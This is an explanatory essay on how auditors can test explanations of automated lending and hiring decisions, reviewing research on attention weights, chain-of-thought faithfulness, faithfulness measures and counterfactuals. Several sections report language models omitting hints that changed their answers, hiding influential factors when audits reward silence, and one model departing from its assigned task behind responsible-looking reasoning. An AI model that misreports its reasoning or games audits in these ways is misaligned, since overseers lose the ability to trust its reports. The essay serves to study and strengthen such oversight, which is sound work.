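An auditor needs faithful explanations, so the most worrying result of the exchange is the trained adversary. On the diabetes task, its attention weights were very different from the original model's, but its predictions differed by 0.015 on average and its F1 score was just as high. An owner who wanted a harmless-looking heat map could in principle train a model to produce one without changing many decisions.

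### Layers, heads and residual connections

All three papers studied models with one or two layers of attention. A large language model has many layers, each with several heads that calculate attention separately, using their own queries, keys and values. A small language model commonly has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 sets of weights for every token it generates. Someone has to choose which sets to show or how to average them, and different choices can highlight different words.

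When layers are stacked, a position in the text can also carry information from words elsewhere. Suppose the last layer gives a weight of 0.9 to the position of the word "job", but an earlier layer filled that position with information from Ms A's postcode at a weight of 0.8. About 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the final mixture then comes from the postcode, even though the last layer's heat map highlights "job".

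Serrano and Smith found signs of this mixing in much smaller models. They often had to remove a large share of the items to change the decision when each word's vector could draw on the whole text, but far fewer when it could draw only on close neighbours. With no mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

Attention weights also leave out the contribution of residual connections, which carry each token's existing vector around the attention step and add it to the result. If the existing vector contributes 5 to a total of 7 and attention contributes 2, a heat map shows only how the model arrived at the 2.

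The 2019 experiments do not settle how well attention explains models like these. Serrano and Smith warned that multiple heads and lower layers might behave differently from what they tested. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a later study that found attention weights interpretable and correlated with measures of importance, but notes that conclusions on both sides rest on a few architectures and a narrow set of tasks.

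*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that assigns attention weights to the sentences of a court case. The paper accepts Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention can be one explanation among several, but it also tests the weights by deleting the highest-weighted sentences and checking whether the predictions change. An auditor can learn more from these deletions than from the weights, which are mainly useful for choosing what to delete.

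### Does the written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Written reasons are easier to read than heat maps of attention weights. But a language model generates its reasons one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that they match the computation behind the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls it unlikely that such explanations come from genuine introspection.

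Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test this reasoning by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question. They ask the question once without the hint and once with it. If the answer switches to the option the hint suggests, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

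Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so length and detail were not signs of honesty. In another experiment, training increased the models' use of hints, but they disclosed that use in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

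Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the lowest-scoring model to 89.9% for the highest, and larger models did not reliably do better. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | What the model was told | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
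|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Authority | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | Someone obtained this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

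The sixth kind of hint, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. The consistency hint resembles a note of an earlier decision, which a benefits claimant's file may contain. If the lowest rate in the table applied there, a model that followed the note would usually not mention it in its reasoning.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. Even scoring the same responses a second way raised Young's overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. But every model tested in these studies sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

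A case file may contain only the final answer and a short rationale, without the reasoning that came first. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the reasoning and the visible answer for words connected with the hint. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the reasoning in 55.4%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 visible answers. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase or count a stray word, but such errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. An owner who files only the visible answer may be discarding the more informative record.

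### Evidence from documents, and reasoning without planted hints

A lender's or benefit agency's system may fetch documents from a database, and the information in them that sways a decision is easy to overlook. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models with public parameters, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models received signs of what a user would like to hear, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. Some versions of the test summarised the preference, while others supplied raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

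To meet a stricter standard than mentioning the cue, the reasoning had to record a decision to adapt the answer to it. All 15 models met this standard less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same words appeared in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also did worse when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

Prompting the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between reporting of cues in users' messages and cues from tools in seven of the 15 models, in some cases because reporting of the message cues got worse. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The study concerns users' preferences, and a model may treat an applicant's postcode or nationality differently. Still, the results give an auditor a good reason to ask for every document the system retrieved,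 because the written reasoning may omit one that affected the decision.

A model's written reasoning can mislead even when it looks conscientious. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports tests in which a Claude Sonnet model gave responsible-looking reasoning after replacing its assigned task with a safety evaluation. Nobody could have detected the substitution without seeing the original instruction. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the structure of the documents without mentioning that it was departing from its task.

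*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) addressed the objection that planted hints are artificial by using ordinary questions. It found answers that depended on plainly illogical steps that were not disclosed in the reasoning. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a separate session to check its own work, it flagged a step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed such an error. It also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so an auditor who relied on this check would investigate many false alarms. The paper takes this kind of result as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors, but the false alarms make it weak evidence of awareness.

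### Written reasons still help predict decisions

The hint experiments test for omissions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model's reasons help someone predict what it will do next. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year or is likely to leave their job.

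Each model gave an answer and a reason. Other language models then predicted how it would answer a question about a similar person, whose description differed in at most two features. They made the prediction once without the reason and once with it. The researchers reported the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

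If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the reason and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The reasons from all 18 models helped the predictors, with gains between 11% and 37%.

Some of the help could come from any sensible explanation, so the researchers replaced each model's reason with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own reasons helped slightly more. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own reasons and 31.7% with the unrelated model's, and the differences were smaller for the other families. This supports the claim that models have some access to their own decision-making. But most of the gain did not depend on that access, since reasons from a model that had only the question and the answer helped nearly as much.

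Between 5% and 15% of the reasons were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and about 7% for the leading ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car stay on course and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve and kill the men, despite its stated principle.

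That example was not typical, though it would alarm anyone looking for discrimination. In the income questions, changing a person's education or occupation made a reason more likely to mislead, but changing their sex, race or age did not. The models also had no clear incentive to hide anything in these tests. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure describes the average case, so a gain of 30% over thousands of questions does not establish that the reason in Ms A's file is a good one.

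### What the file supports

Suppose Ms A's file contains both a heat map that shades the words "new job" and a model-written sentence that attributes the refusal to her short time in employment. If the owner identifies the layer and head, and the auditor can reproduce the weights, the heat map establishes that this part of the network gave those words a high weight. It does not establish that those words led to the refusal or that her unshaded postcode played no part. It is most useful for choosing which words to remove first in a test.

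The sentence is evidence of the reason the lender's system gave. An auditor can also test that reason by checking whether a longer employment record changes the result and a different postcode does not. If the model behaves otherwise, the lender has a problem even if no one intended to mislead. Name-swap tests of hiring models use the same method on facts that an employer would never list as a reason.

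The sentence doesn't mention her postcode, but this is only limited evidence that the postcode had no influence. Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that the postcode influenced the decision, and assumes generously that the model never mentions a factor that had no influence. If the full reasoning mentions real influences 70% of the time, as in Young's tests overall, the omission lowers the probability from 50% to about 23%. If the file holds only the visible answer, which mentioned the hint in about a third of cases, the probability falls only to about 40%. These figures are only an illustration, because the rates for postcodes could be quite different from those for planted hints. A mention of her postcode would be a strong reason to test for its influence straight away.

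Tests should cover factors that the rationale leaves out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor who checks mainly the factors a model reports gives it an incentive to report fewer. The auditor also needs the original instructions, the retrieved documents, the model's version and settings, and the full reasoning if the supplier releases it. Several fresh runs on the same case are useful too, since *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that both answers and explanations can vary between runs.

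The file should also record which model wrote the rationale and when. A lender could use one model to make the decision and another to write the reasons after a complaint arrives. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that the second model's account might predict other decisions fairly well. But it would still be a guess about Ms A's refusal by a model that didn't make the decision, and the lender should label it as a guess.

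## Checking whether the explanation describes the model

An owner's attributions, heat maps and written reasons are claims about the model that an auditor can test. The auditor should test them before anyone relies on them, because owners can shape explanations to make a model look harmless, and honest owners can supply wrong ones by mistake. Several tests are available, and they can give opposite results for the same explanation.

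### Removing and replacing inputs

Most faithfulness tests change the input and compare the model's response with what the explanation implies. Shanklin and colleagues examine three common measures, where s(x) is the model's score in favour of the outcome that the owner is explaining:

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the named inputs)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named inputs)

Infidelity = average of (change the attributions predict − change observed)²

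Comprehensiveness should be high because removing the real reasons should weaken support for the decision. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the real reasons should support the decision without other inputs. Infidelity should also be low, but it applies to attributions, not to a plain list of reasons.

An auditor can remove a word from a text by deleting it, but a loan application always has some postcode, so the auditor has to substitute another. Ms A's postcode is outside the favoured area, which is coded as 0, and she scored 70. If "removing" her postcode means setting it to 0, her score stays the same. If it means substituting the favoured postcode, her score rises to 90. The auditor therefore faces the same choice of reference data as the owner did when calculating attributions. As with some versions of SHAP, the replacement can also create an applicant who could not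 exist, and the auditor may learn little from the model's response to such a case about how it treats real people.

### Why the tests disagree

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has a high card balance. An applicant has both problems, and the lender gives the missed payment as its reason. The explanation passes the sufficiency test because the lender still refuses when the auditor removes only the high balance from the application. It fails the comprehensiveness test because the lender also refuses when the auditor removes only the missed payment. If the lender refused only people with both problems, the same explanation would fail the sufficiency test and pass the comprehensiveness test.

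Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts can affect all three measures at once. They construct a model with four inputs that gives one case a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three sets of attributions for that case, using the two highest-ranked inputs as the named reasons:

| Attributions to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
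|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The one in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but the two inputs it ranks highest produce a score of only 1 on their own. Adding an input never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't an unusual one.

The paper rewrites eight published tests in a common form that specifies which comparisons each test makes, which response counts as favourable, and how the results are combined. Some check whether attributions predict changes in the score. Others check whether disturbing the important inputs changes the score, or whether those inputs alone are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests differ because the word "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims. "We refused her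 because of her postcode" could mean that the lender would have approved her with another postcode, or that her postcode was enough for a refusal whatever else she had written. Either claim can be true or false of the same model.

This is more useful to an auditor than searching for the best measure, because the purpose of an explanation can help determine what it should claim. The paper's example is a US refusal notice. Short credit history and high card use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so each gets 2, and a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries instead. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the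 listed problems. If the card figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

A test that changes one input at a time would have detected this, but it fails when either of two problems is enough for a refusal. Fixing only one doesn't change the decision, so the test gives no weight to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which rule should determine the reasons on a notice. An auditor can at least require the owner to state in writing what its stated reasons mean, and choose a test that matches before seeing any results.

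### Sanity checks

At a minimum, an explanation that describes a model should change when someone replaces the model with a very different one. One sanity check is to train a second model on random labels, so that it learns nothing useful, and run the explanation method on both. Bordt and colleagues used this setup in their breast cancer experiment, and the SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

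Failing the check is a good reason to distrust the method for that use, but passing it is much weaker evidence in the method's favor. Bordt and colleagues accept that sanity checks can weed out methods that are insensitive to the model, but they do not accept that the checks can show which of two plausible explanations is more correct. They compare that question to asking which of two ways of clustering the same data is right. The check also requires training a second model, so an auditor without the training data has to rely on the owner to run it.

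### A local explanation as a region and a rule

Many explanations imply that the model follows a simple rule for people similar to the decision subject. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) turns this claim into something an auditor can measure. It defines a local explanation of a decision about person x as a region Rₓ of possible applicants that includes x, paired with a simple rule gₓ that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions inside that region.

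For Ms A, the region could be all applicants from outside the favoured area, and the rule could be "refuse". Those applicants score 40 or 70 and the threshold is 75, so the rule is always right. If the owner instead chose all applicants with steady income, the rule would be wrong for half of them, because those in the favoured area score 90.

The share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong is the local loss:

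L(x) = Pr[ gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in Rₓ ]

Here f is the model and x′ is an applicant drawn at random. The local loss is 0 for the rule about postcodes and 0.5 for the one about income. To judge the owner's explanations as a whole, the auditor picks the largest error she is willing to accept, γ, and finds the share of explanations that reach or exceed it. This is the explainability loss:

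L_γ = Pr[ L(x) ≥ γ ]

A plain average would not show how the local losses are distributed. An average of 10% could mean that every explanation is slightly wrong, or that one in ten is worthless and the rest are perfect.

A trustworthy explanation needs a low loss, but a low loss is not enough. If the region contains only Ms A, the rule "refuse" is perfectly accurate, but she learns nothing from it. The auditor should therefore also check the region's size. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure it as the share of all applicants who fall inside the region. They define the locality of an explanation method, λ, as the smallest such share among its explanations, so a small λ means that at least one region is very narrow.

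The definition fits Anchors particularly well, since that method looks for ranges of the inputs within which the model's decision almost always stays the same. LIME and gradient methods fit less well because they imply a linear rule near the applicant but may not specify how near. SHAP doesn't fit because it specifies neither a region nor a rule, so an owner who supplies only SHAP values gives the auditor nothing to check in this way.

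### How many decisions the auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor with very little access, such as an organisation that collects decisions and explanations from applicants. The auditor sees the decision and explanation given to each person in a random sample, but cannot make up applicants.

To check one person's explanation, an auditor needs neighbours, meaning other people in the sample who fall inside the explanation's region. Suppose each region holds one applicant in 10,000 and she has collected 1,000 decisions. Each explanation would then have about 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 neighbours on average. Around 905 of the explanations would have no neighbours, 90 would have one, and 5 would have two or more.

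Her sample still contains about 100 neighbours in total, so if 10 of them contradict the rule that should cover them, she can estimate that the rules are wrong roughly 10% of the time. But she cannot tell whether all the explanations are slightly wrong or a tenth of them are worthless, which the explainability loss is meant to reveal. To expect even ten neighbours per explanation, she would need 100,000 decisions.

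The paper's lower bound shows that cleverer statistics cannot remove this problem in general. Whatever method the auditor uses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which she will be wrong at least a third of the time if her sample is no larger than

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the two error tolerances that define an accurate estimate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the requirement grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, so regions a tenth of the size call for nearly ten times as much data. This holds even when the explanations are as simple as Anchors' ranges with a single decision inside each. The constants in the proof are loose, though, and at one applicant in 10,000 the formal bound excludes very little. The neighbour count above is better evidence of the difficulty at that scale.

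The upper bound gives an amount of data that is enough. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the tolerance around the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the tolerance in the final share. The auditor's procedure is to split her sample in two and use one half to check the explanations in the other. With γ and ε₁ both at 0.1 and ε₂ at 0.05, regions that hold a tenth of all applicants need on the order of 100,000 decisions. Regions that hold one in 10,000 need on the order of 100 million.

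Whether real regions are that small depends on the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule within a ball around it either has a local loss of at least one sixth or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the cases, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with 10 inputs and less than one in a billion with 20. The example is artificial, and loan data may allow much larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect Anchors to remain auditable on tables with few inputs, and they expect the worst problems with images.

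The authors conclude from this that people without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are sound. "Never" is too strong for wide regions like the one for Ms A's postcode, where 1,000 decisions would include about 500 neighbours. For narrow regions the conclusion looks right, but only if the auditor has to wait for suitable applicants. An auditor with query access can invent 1,000 applicants inside the region and submit them. The region's rarity is then no longer the main obstacle, though she still has to know where the region ends and make the applicants realistic.

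### Checking the factors that nobody reported

Even with query access, an auditor can rarely test every input in every case. Zhang and colleagues show that the natural shortcut, running most of the tests on the inputs the owner ranks as most important, rewards the owner for leaving things out.

In their setting, a language model answers a question and then gives each factor j in the input an importance pⱼ between 0 and 1. The correct value, Δⱼ, is the probability that replacing the factor changes the answer. The auditor cannot observe Δⱼ directly, so she replaces the factor n times and records the share of answers that change, D̂ⱼ. The model's score is

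Score = −Σ (pⱼ − D̂ⱼ)²

with the sum taken over the factors she tests. The best possible score is 0. If she chooses those factors without looking at the report, and every factor has some chance of a test, the model does best on average by reporting the true values.

The problem comes from chance variation in the tests. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time, and the model accurately reports 0.5. With three replacements, the share that change the answer can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but never 0.5, so the accurate report always incurs a loss. With Δ = 0.5 and n = 3, the average loss is Δ(1 − Δ)/n = 0.25/3, about 0.083. If the auditor tests factors in proportion to their reported importance, the model can avoid both the test and the loss by reporting 0. A bonus for each reported factor the auditor tests does not solve the problem, because the model can then gain by reporting factors that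 had no influence.

The remedy is to set aside a share α of the tests and spread it over all the factors, whatever the report contains. With k tests and m factors, the expected number of tests for factor j becomes

α × k/m + (1 − α) × k × pⱼ/Σp

The total number of tests stays the same, but silence no longer buys safety.

Zhang and colleagues find that a share of 10% is enough in nearly all of their cases, but their formula shows that it isn't always enough. If two factors each change the answer half the time and each test uses three replacements, an honest report beats complete silence only if α is above 25%. With ten replacements, the threshold falls to about 9%. An auditor with noisy results therefore needs either more replacements per test or a larger reserve. The formula compares an honest report only with complete silence, and the evidence that the reserve deters partial omissions comes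 from simulations.

Those simulations used 4,000 records from five Qwen and DeepSeek models on four sets of questions to calculate what a purely self-interested reporter would do. When the choice of tests depended on the report, the reporter gave the true value for 63.1% of factors and reported the other 36.9% as zero. With the bonus, it inflated 63.1% of factors. The matching figures suggest that those 63.1% were factors with no influence, whose true value was zero, and that the reporter had hidden practically every factor that mattered. When the choice of tests did not depend on the report, the reporter was honest about every factor. With a 10% reserve, it was honest about roughly 98%. Two other scoring formulas produced the same pattern, so the cause is the choice of what to test.

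Real language models followed the incentive less closely. When the researchers showed them the expected reward for each possible report, they almost always chose silence under report-driven testing and honesty under independent testing. They adapted much less when given only a description of the rules. These results are weak evidence that current models dodge audits on their own initiative. But the people who prepare an owner's explanations can work out the incentive themselves, so the argument applies equally to them.

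Omissions also occurred without any incentive. In questions designed to reveal social bias, the models often understated the influence of people's identity. One question described a job interview in which Helen did badly on the maths and John did well, and asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and rated gender as having no importance, although changing gender altered the answer. An auditor who tested only the factors the model reported as important would have missed this dependence. The dependence alone doesn't show bias, since exchanging the two people could also change the correct answer.

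The same approach would suit a lender with 50 inputs. If the auditor tests ten at random in each case file, an unreported postcode has a 20% chance of being tested in any one file and about a 99% chance of being tested at least once across 20 files. She can also raise the odds of testing inputs that might stand in for race or sex. Changing one factor at a time still misses some combinations, such as two problems that would each cause a refusal on their own.

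### Does query access make explanations redundant?

The auditor could instead spend this effort testing the model itself, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. If she can submit cases to find out whether Ms A's explanation is true, she can also submit cases to find out whether postcodes affect refusals, so the explanation is redundant. Bordt and colleagues do not think fuller access makes the explanation useful either. An auditor who can read the code can confirm that the owner ran its chosen method properly, but she cannot show that another reasonable method would have been more correct.

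*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) offers a reply based on the number of queries an audit needs. It considers an auditor who wants to know whether a particular input, such as sex, ever affects a model's decisions. Without explanations, she can submit random pairs of applicants who differ only in that input until a pair gets different outcomes. If 1% of all such pairs would get different outcomes, she needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one that does.

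An explanation can shorten the search. Suppose the model is linear, the inputs can take any value, and each answer comes with a counterfactual explanation that gives the nearest input with a different decision. The shortest route across a linear model's threshold changes each input in proportion to its weight. If the invented lender's two inputs were continuous, the nearest approval for Ms A would add about 0.115 to her income value and 0.077 to her postcode value, in the same 3:2 ratio as their weights, 30 and 20. The change in the postcode value proves that the model uses postcode, so an auditor needs only one query to establish this. This works even for an applicant who scores 40, although changing only that applicant's postcode would not change the lender's refusal.

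Other explanations help less reliably. In the worst case, ranges from Anchors give the auditor no information beyond the decisions, although in a test on income data, typical ranges more than halved the number of queries needed. For decision trees, the owner can disclose the path each case took through the tree. Using these paths on a credit-default dataset, with a tree 15 levels deep, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries to detect the influence of sex, compared with 905 for random testing. On the income data, with a tree nine levels deep, the averages were 11 and 248.

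These savings depend on the strong assumptions that the auditor knows the type of model, that she and the owner agree on the explanation method beforehand, and that the owner answers truthfully. Yadav and colleagues also consider an owner who gives correct decisions but false explanations. The auditor can check a range from Anchors by sampling cases inside it, but measuring its accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence could take more than 18,000 samples, whereas the random search for a 1% effect took 299 pairs, or 598 queries. They therefore recommend testing without explanations when the owner is likely to lie, which is close to Bordt and colleagues' position.

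Counterfactual explanations are easier to disprove. One query shows whether the suggested change alters the decision. To test whether it is the smallest change that does, the auditor can sample closer cases, and finding one with a different decision proves the explanation wrong. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is right. If the owner answers every query from a substitute model, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers, so the authors suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. They also mention cryptographic proofs, but as a way to keep the model confidential during an audit.

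### An explanation chosen by the regulator

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) describes a different use for explanations, in which a regulator oversees a lender whose model is too complex for anyone to understand completely. The regulator sees a simplified version of the model, a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few variables, and limits what that regression may look like. The lender can then build any model whose regression stays within those limits.

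In the mathematical analysis, the lender accepts the regulator's terms for the part of its model that the regression captures and keeps its own preferred version of everything else. The regulator's control therefore depends on which variables the regression uses. A general-purpose explanation uses the variables that best summarise the scores, but Blattner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the regulator does better with the variables that best capture the difference between what it wants and what the lender wants. If the regulator is concerned about the approval gap between two groups, those are the variables that best predict which group a person belongs to.

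Their hiring example shows why. A manager scores job applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their CV, which are more common among women. A summary in terms of degrees may describe most of the scoring accurately, but it leaves the manager free to penalise gaps as heavily as before, whereas a summary in terms of gaps limits that penalty.

The researchers tested this on about 300,000 US credit records with 518 variables, using a model made of many decision trees. With no restrictions, the lender's approval rate would have been 4.5 percentage points higher for non-minority applicants than for minority applicants. Limits on the general-purpose explanation reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and limits on the targeted one reduced it almost to zero, while the scores remained good predictors of risk. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model instead reduced the gap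 by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

That last comparison challenges the idea that simple, readable models are always the safer choice. In the theory, though, full transparency is better when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe than the regulator's disagreement with the lender. The experiment was also a simulation on real credit records, with no lender looking for ways around the limits, and the researchers had to infer people's ethnicity from their names and locations. Finally, the regulator has to know in advance what it is worried about, because a targeted explanation for ethnicity may do little to limit discrimination by age.

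### What the disagreement depends on

The three papers use the word "explanation" for quite different things:

| | Who chooses the explanation | Is the owner truthful? | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues | The owner | Not necessarily | One decision |
| Yadav and colleagues | The owner and auditor agree on a method | Yes, in the main results | One decision at a time, as a clue to the whole model |
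| Blattner and colleagues | The regulator | Yes, the summary is accurate | The whole model |

Control over what to look for seems to matter most. The overseer has that control in the regulator's targeted regression, which makes it more like the tests that Bordt and colleagues recommend than the explanations they criticise. They would probably add that a regulator with query access can measure the approval gap directly. It can, but measuring the gap reveals a problem only once the model is finished, whereas the targeted explanation gives the lender a limit to respect while building it.

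Yadav and colleagues differ from the other side of the argument over truthfulness, and how much this matters depends on how many queries the auditor can make. If she can run a million cases overnight, she gains little by saving a few hundred and doesn't need to trust the owner. If the owner allows her only 50 queries, an explanation may be the best available guide to which inputs to try. She can use it this way without believing it, provided she keeps some queries for inputs it doesn't mention. Any difference she finds between two submitted cases is evidence from the model's own decisions, even if a misleading explanation led her to try them.

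An audit can also test the explanation itself, in which case the explanation cannot be redundant. US rules require a lender's stated reasons to describe accurately the factors it considered. Suppose the invented lender tells Ms A that it refused her for insufficient income. An auditor who ignores that statement and tests for discrimination may learn a good deal about postcodes, but she has to test the stated reason to establish whether the lender told Ms A the truth. Ms A already has the full 30 points for steady income, so no change to that input could have won her the loan, whereas a change of postcode would have.

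## Testing what would have changed a decision

Ms A would have got her loan if she had lived in the favoured area. A statement like this, about what would have happened if some fact had been different, is a counterfactual. The literature on automated decisions uses the word for three different things. A counterfactual explanation is the owner's statement of a change to the input that would have altered the decision. A counterfactual test is an experiment in which the auditor changes chosen facts in a case, resubmits it and observes whether the decision changes. Counterfactual fairness is a definition of equal treatment under which a decision is fair to a person only if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The lender could give Ms A a true counterfactual explanation and pass a counterfactual test on her recorded ethnicity, and its formula could still be counterfactually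 unfair to her.

### How an owner finds a counterfactual explanation

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that owners offer counterfactuals with automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. They argued that such a statement can help a person understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, and that the bank can provide it without revealing how its model works.

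To find one, a computer searches for an altered application x′ that stays close to the real application x but gets the desired output y′. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model. The first term penalises an altered application whose output misses the target, and d measures how far the application has moved. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

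d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies between people. If that figure is £10,000 for income and two years for time in a job, a raise of £5,000 counts as 0.5 and two more years in the job count as 1, so the search prefers the raise. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which are easier to follow.

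Other distances can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which could only be 0 or 1 in the data. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4.

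The corrected search also changed the race of Black students to white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues warn, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to reach a different decision.

### More than a hundred explanations for one person

The invented lender can offer Ms A only one counterfactual, a change of postcode. A lender whose model has more inputs has far more counterfactuals to choose from. On the German Credit data, which has 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual, all for the same model.

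The changes that would reverse a decision depend on the model. Bordt and colleagues took explanations that worked for a model made of many decision trees and tried them on a logistic regression that was about as accurate. Fewer than half still worked. An applicant who spends a year following a lender's advice may therefore still be rejected if the lender has switched models. On breast cancer data, the researchers also found many explanations that required changing only one input for a linear model, but none for a random forest.

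Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, because a single one may rest on a fact that the applicant cannot change. But the owner still decides which ones to show.

### When choosing becomes cherry-picking

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem precisely. The owner specifies which models and search methods it uses and how it ranks the results, for instance by fewest changes. The admissible explanations for a person are all those that these models and methods can produce. The owner cherry-picks if it reports any explanation other than the top-ranked one.

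In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. One explanation is that she would have been accepted if she earned €28,000 and were a man. Another is that she would have been accepted if she earned €26,000, had a permanent job and were a year older. The first changes the fewest inputs, so a lender that ranks explanations by number of changes but reports the second has cherry-picked. But if the lender puts all the inputs on a common scale and ranks by distance, the second comes first because its distance is 1.025 and the other's is 1.044. A lender that looks at both explanations before choosing its ranking rule can hide the gender effect and still appear to follow a standard procedure. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance.

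An auditor's chance of catching an owner who cherry-picks explanations depends on her access. If she has the code, the model, the ranking rule and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), she can rerun the whole procedure. Hinns and colleagues simulated an owner that claimed to choose the explanations of income predictions with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases showed no sign of this, but in eight of the first 100 the stated rule would have chosen a better explanation. Even a rerun that reproduces the owner's explanations shows only that they fit the declared procedure, because the owner may have tried other procedures without disclosing them.

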